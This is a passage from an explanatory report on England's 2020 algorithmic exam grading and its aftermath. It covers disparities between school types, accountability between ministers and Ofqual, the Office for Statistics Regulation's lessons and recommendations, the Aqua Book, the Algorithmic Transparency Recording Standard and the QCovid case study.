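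The July warnings had also covered teachers' judgements. Tes' *MPs warn of 2020 GCSE and A-level grading bias* (2020) reports the MPs' concern that the system could be biased against students from disadvantaged and minority ethnic backgrounds. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (2021) compared teachers' grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019 to see whether teachers' judgements had changed who did well. Teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average, Teaching Times reports, but most of the relationships between grades and the characteristics of students and schools were remarkably stable. The fear of widespread group bias therefore has little support in the data, although all of this evidence comes from the regulator that ran the process and treats earlier years' exam results as the standard of fairness. The evidence doesn't address the warning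 about exceptional students and improving schools, because group averages cannot detect them.

### Small classes and types of school

Ofqual's equality checks also included little about differences between types of school, which were larger. Ofqual reported the following changes in A-level results between 2019 and the calculated grades of 2020.

| Type of centre | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change (points) | Change at C or above (points) |
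|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent school | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 | +2.3 |
| Comprehensive school | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Sixth-form, further education or tertiary college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Other | 24.4% | 28.0% | +3.6 | +5.0 |

Ofqual commented that changes also differ by type of centre in a typical year. But they differed much less between 2018 and 2019, when the share at A or above fell by 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points at all five main types of centre. In 2020, the changes ranged from 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points.

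The rule that let small classes keep their teachers' grades is the most likely reason for the independent schools' rise. Its effect is clear when subjects are compared. In German, 69.7% of centres had groups small enough to be fully exempt from the model, and the share of grades at A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points. In psychology, 8.3% of centres had groups that small, and the share rose by 0.5 points. Independent schools tend to teach in smaller groups, while sixth-form colleges often enter large numbers for each subject. But Ofqual counted small classes by subject and not by type of school, so its figures do not show how much of the independent schools' rise came from the rule.

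Colleges appear to be the exception in the table. The share of top grades at colleges grew by about 1% in relative terms, compared with 10% at comprehensives and about 11% at independent schools, which started from a much higher base. Public anger focused on the advantage to independent schools, though.

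## Accountability, the recommendations and what followed

Ofqual took much of the blame for the 2020 grades. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told students that a "mutant algorithm" was at fault, and Schools Week reported that ministers tried to blame the regulator. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned. The Office for Statistics Regulation, however, found that the teams in all the regulators and exam boards had acted with honesty and integrity and had tried to give students the most accurate grades.

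This finding concerns only motives, and a team can act honestly and still choose a poor method or take on an impossible task. The OSR had declined to judge either the regulators' performance or ministers' policy. The Royal Statistical Society, which said it had never accused anyone of bad faith, accepted that the review would not settle who was politically accountable. It thought that was more properly a task for the House of Commons Education Committee.

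### Ministers' aims and regulators' methods

The OSR distinguished between a model's commissioner and its developer. The commissioner, typically a minister, asks for a model and sets its aims. The developer, typically a team of officials from several professions, builds it. In England in 2020, the Education Secretary was the commissioner and Ofqual was the main developer.

The minister's instruction that grades should follow a similar pattern to other years largely determined how far results had to fall below teachers' grades. Ofqual decided how to distribute the reduction through its formula, its use of each centre's past results and its exemption for small classes. A student who lost a grade at a large sixth-form college could therefore hold the minister responsible for the number of reductions, and Ofqual for exempting a fellow student in a very small German class.

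Responsibility is harder to divide if the developer should have told the commissioner that the task was impossible. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, argued that if Ofqual had put accuracy for individual students first, there might not have been enough good data for an acceptable model. Huy Duong, the IT consultant who had tested standardisation on one school's results, commented under the Schools Week article that to hold down grade inflation, Ofqual had gone far beyond what was statistically valid. He wrote that the public was right not to have confidence in the grades.

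### Lessons for developers and commissioners

The Office for Statistics Regulation grouped its 40 lessons for developers under three principles. "Be open and trustworthy" covers explaining a model's aims and limitations, acting on feedback, and ensuring its use is ethical and legal. "Be rigorous and ensure quality throughout" covers clear governance, a full range of experts, and checks on both data and results. "Meet the need and provide public value" covers asking whether a model is the right approach and testing its acceptability with every affected group. Mulligan's *QCovid® case study* describes one of the lessons as being clear about how people can appeal against decisions made automatically by an algorithm.

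The review's separate advice to commissioners was to know what they want a model to achieve, and to ask whether the public would accept its results even if they were "right". They should understand its assumptions and advise developers on which are acceptable. They should also stay involved throughout, with regular reviews of whether the model will meet the policy aim.

In 2020, the end of June would have been a good time for such a review. Schools had already submitted their grades, so officials could have compared the national totals with earlier years and estimated how many grades would have to fall. Ministers would then have had about six weeks to decide whether to defend reductions on that scale or relax the limit.

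### Teachers rather than algorithms

For 2021, the government chose not to use a grading algorithm. The Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, had promised in January to trust "teachers rather than algorithms", and Ofqual and the Department for Education set out their approach after what Ofqual called its largest-ever public consultation. Ed Humpherson, Director General of the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), said in *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* that public debate about algorithms swung between blind optimism and complete rejection.

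The Royal Statistical Society thought Williamson had drawn the wrong lesson. It believed the 2020 process had relied too heavily on a model, but that the 2021 plans risked a "laissez-faire attitude" in schools and referred only vaguely to statistical checks. Sharon Witherspoon, the Society's vice-president for education, said the review suggested that algorithms must be fit for purpose, not that they had no role. The Society wanted schools to use their past results to guide their grading, and exam boards to use the same data to query unusual grades before results day.

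These checks would not have required a computer to change anybody's grade. They also addressed the problem that some centres graded more generously than others, which dropping the model did not solve.

### The five recommendations

The OSR addressed its formal recommendations mainly to the centre of government. In 2021, the National Statistician headed the Analysis Function and the new Central Digital and Data Office led the Digital Function. Both functions are professional networks that cut across departments. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was a government body that advised on the responsible use of data and AI.

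| | Who was to act | What the OSR recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads of the Analysis and Digital Functions | Provide consistent, joined-up leadership on the use of models |
| 2 | Both functions, supported by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Create a comprehensive directory of guidance for government bodies using models |
| 3 | Both functions and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Develop guidance on testing whether the public will accept a model |
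| 4 | Anyone commissioning or developing a model | Make accountability clear, including the roles of commissioner and developer and the communication between them |
| 5 | Any government body developing advanced statistical models with high public value | Consult the National Statistician |

The OSR wanted this work to involve the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which have their own experts. It also promised to produce its own guidance and clarify its role when public bodies use models.

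### The Aqua Book and its origins

The fourth recommendation referred to existing advice in the Aqua Book, the government's guide to checking the quality of analysis. The guide grew out of a failed competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line, which the government cancelled in October 2012 after finding serious technical flaws in the process. The civil service's leaders then asked Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the most senior official at the Treasury, to review how departments checked their models.

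HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) recommended that one senior person should be responsible for each model throughout its life. It also said that departments should openly acknowledge when a lack of time had prevented proper checks on an important model. Several organisations the review team consulted said that analysts must be able to say "no" when decision makers rely on a model more than is justified. A working group set up after the review compiled the first Aqua Book, which the government published in 2015.

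Much of this advice fits the exam models closely, and it was seven years old when Ofqual began work. The Treasury had addressed its recommendations to departments and their arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers. A lack of written guidance on accountability is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for what went wrong in England, and more guidance would probably not prevent a repeat.

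The guide's new edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), defines four roles. The commissioner sets the requirements and accepts the finished analysis as fit for purpose. The analyst designs and carries out the work, and an assurer, who must be independent of the analyst, checks it. An approver then scrutinises the work of both the analyst and the assurer. A team can fill any of these roles, but one person is accountable for each.

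The new edition also makes a commissioning department accountable for meeting the book's requirements when it works with an arm's-length body. Its definition of these bodies includes non-ministerial departments such as Ofqual. Under these rules, the Department for Education would have had to accept Ofqual's model as fit for purpose, which would have made it harder for ministers to blame others for the algorithm.

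The book's introduction attributes its new material to feedback from users and changes in analysts' methods, including the spread of machine learning. It does not mention the OSR's review, and the OSR described its fourth recommendation as in line with the Aqua Book already in place. The clearer rules are consistent with what the OSR wanted, but there is no good reason to credit the review with them.

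### Leadership, directory and acceptability testing

The other recommendations have had fewer visible results. *Guidance for Models*, which the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) published in August 2022, 17 months after the review, still described the directory as something the OSR had recommended. The guidance listed places to look for help instead, including the data protection regulator, the Alan Turing Institute, the Office for National Statistics and an internal handbook at the tax authority. A newcomer with a question about models would have had to work out which of these to approach, which was the confusion the OSR had complained about. No joint directory appears to have followed. The 2025 Aqua Book has a resources section, but it only collects material mentioned elsewhere in the book.

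The bodies named in the third recommendation also do not appear to have published dedicated guidance on acceptability testing. The Government Analysis Function advises that analysis with a significant effect on the public may need more checking. However, its definition of good-quality analysis includes acceptance by the commissioner but not by the people affected. The 2020 model could therefore have met that part of the definition until ministers withdrew it.

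There is little public sign of the joint leadership the OSR wanted. Fifteen people from across the Analysis Function, including statisticians, economists and actuaries, revised the Aqua Book, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025). Meanwhile, the government's digital teams developed a separate standard for publishing information about algorithms.

Reorganisation may have made it harder to follow through on the recommendations. In 2024 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Central Digital and Data Office joined an enlarged Government Digital Service in 2025.

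The fifth recommendation was that public bodies consult the National Statistician, but it is unclear how often they have done so. The Aqua Book's advice on finding independent reviewers lists other departments, the Government Actuary's Department, universities and contractors, but not the National Statistician.

### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The government's most substantial later measure on openness is the digital teams' Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in November 2021. It is a template in which public bodies explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The government publishes the completed records online. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, uses the 2020 exam grades as an example of why such a standard is necessary, but does not link the standard to the OSR's review.

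Few bodies published records while the standard was voluntary. In February 2024 the government announced that departments would have to use it, and the following month the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) announced a new online repository. By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

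According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the requirement now covers all government departments and the arm's-length bodies that deliver public services or deal directly with the public. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for helping departments adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting did not mean teams would immediately submit their records, so her team had to plan how to engage with them.

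By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025, according to Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. This did not cover arm's-length bodies and relied on departments to identify their own tools. The total reached 125 records by April 2026. An unofficial count in August, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, found 136 records from 73 public bodies.

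Some of this resembles what the Royal Statistical Society wanted. Its *Post-election briefing* (2024) cited the OSR's three principles and singled out openness as fundamental. It called for a public register of complex algorithms and AI tools in the public sector, with published risk assessments for those that directly affect people. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) records that when an MP asked in early 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, the minister pointed to the transparency standard.

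The standard would have made only a limited difference in 2020. It probably would have covered Ofqual's model, because the model heavily influenced decisions about the public. But the devolved governments decide how the standard applies in their own areas, so it would not automatically have covered the models in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a record, a public body also explains choices it has already made, whereas the Society had wanted people to discuss the alternatives first.

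### Testing the lessons on QCovid

The OSR tested its lessons on a second pandemic model, which the public had accepted more readily. England's Chief Medical Officer commissioned QCovid in 2020 to estimate a person's risk of catching COVID-19 and dying from it. A team led by the University of Oxford built the model from the health records of more than eight million people and checked it against the records of over two million others. NHS Digital then ran it on patients' records in England and added patients at high risk to the list of people the government advised to shield by staying at home and avoiding contact with others. The patients it added also received priority for vaccination.

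Mulligan, a methods specialist at the OSR, reports that the lessons applied well. The developers had involved researchers from all four nations, submitted the model to peer review and outside validation, and published the code. The lesson about appeals mattered less, because shielding was advisory and people could take themselves off the list. The exercise also produced a new lesson about how often developers should refresh a model's data. This issue had not come up with the grading models because they were designed for a single use. This addition is probably why the OSR's 2022 guidance refers to 41 lessons.

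Mulligan presents QCovid as evidence that models can command public confidence when developers follow the OSR's principles. The comparison is weaker than it looks because QCovid was much easier for the public to accept. It offered people advice and earlier vaccination, and anyone who disagreed with the result could ignore it. The grading models took something away from students and gave them little time to object. Differences in openness therefore may not explain why QCovid kept public confidence and Ofqual's model lost it. The case study also includes no survey or other direct measure of public opinion.

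### The OSR's guidance and its position on AI

The OSR used an article for the Government Actuary's Department's blog, *A new model for modelling* (2021), to explain why it was writing its own guidance. Existing guides dealt with either the ethics of models or their technical construction, and the OSR had found none that covered both along with the social side. It published a first version in October 2021 and a final one in August 2022. Barrington says in *A model's journey to Trustworthiness, Quality and Value* that the final version incorporates all the lessons from the exam review and the QCovid study. The final version also refers less to the Code of Practice for Statistics, because analysts had told the OSR that the messages were stronger without it.

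The guidance turns several of the review's criticisms into instructions. Developers should expose their methods to a wide professional audience and explain the limitations of any process that a model replaces. People should check a varied sample of individual results by hand, and there should be time to challenge results before they become final. In one hypothetical example, a model scores children's reading ages, and the scores affect which class they join. Since nobody could foresee the effect on every child, the Office for Statistics Regulation recommends a trial phase.

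Developers would have had time for few of these steps between March and August 2020. The guidance also tells developers to ask, before they start, whether they have time to consider trustworthiness, quality and value properly before the model is needed. For the exam models, they probably did not. The guidance says that a model may not be the best way to answer a question, which gives a developer grounds to question whether one should be commissioned.

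The guidance calls for a chain of accountability, so that everyone knows who made each decision and who answers for errors. An "accountable officer", such as an organisation's chief statistician, is at the top. The chain would help to trace a coding mistake or a badly chosen formula. It is less useful when the problem starts with the model's aim, as it partly did in 2020, because the minister who sets the aim is outside the chain.

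The OSR promised to clarify its own role, and the role it has described is limited. Its guidance, which is still on its website, is not a regulatory document for AI, and the OSR says it does not intend to regulate all AI tools. It believes effective regulation needs agreement across sectors, and it takes part in work towards that agreement. Barrington argues that a statistics regulator still has reason to give advice, because AI is essentially complex statistical modelling on a larger scale and often affects the public.

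Organisations can also commit publicly to the Code for work that is not official statistics, but this is voluntary. The 2020 grades were not official statistics, so a public body building a similar model today could choose whether to follow the OSR's guidance.
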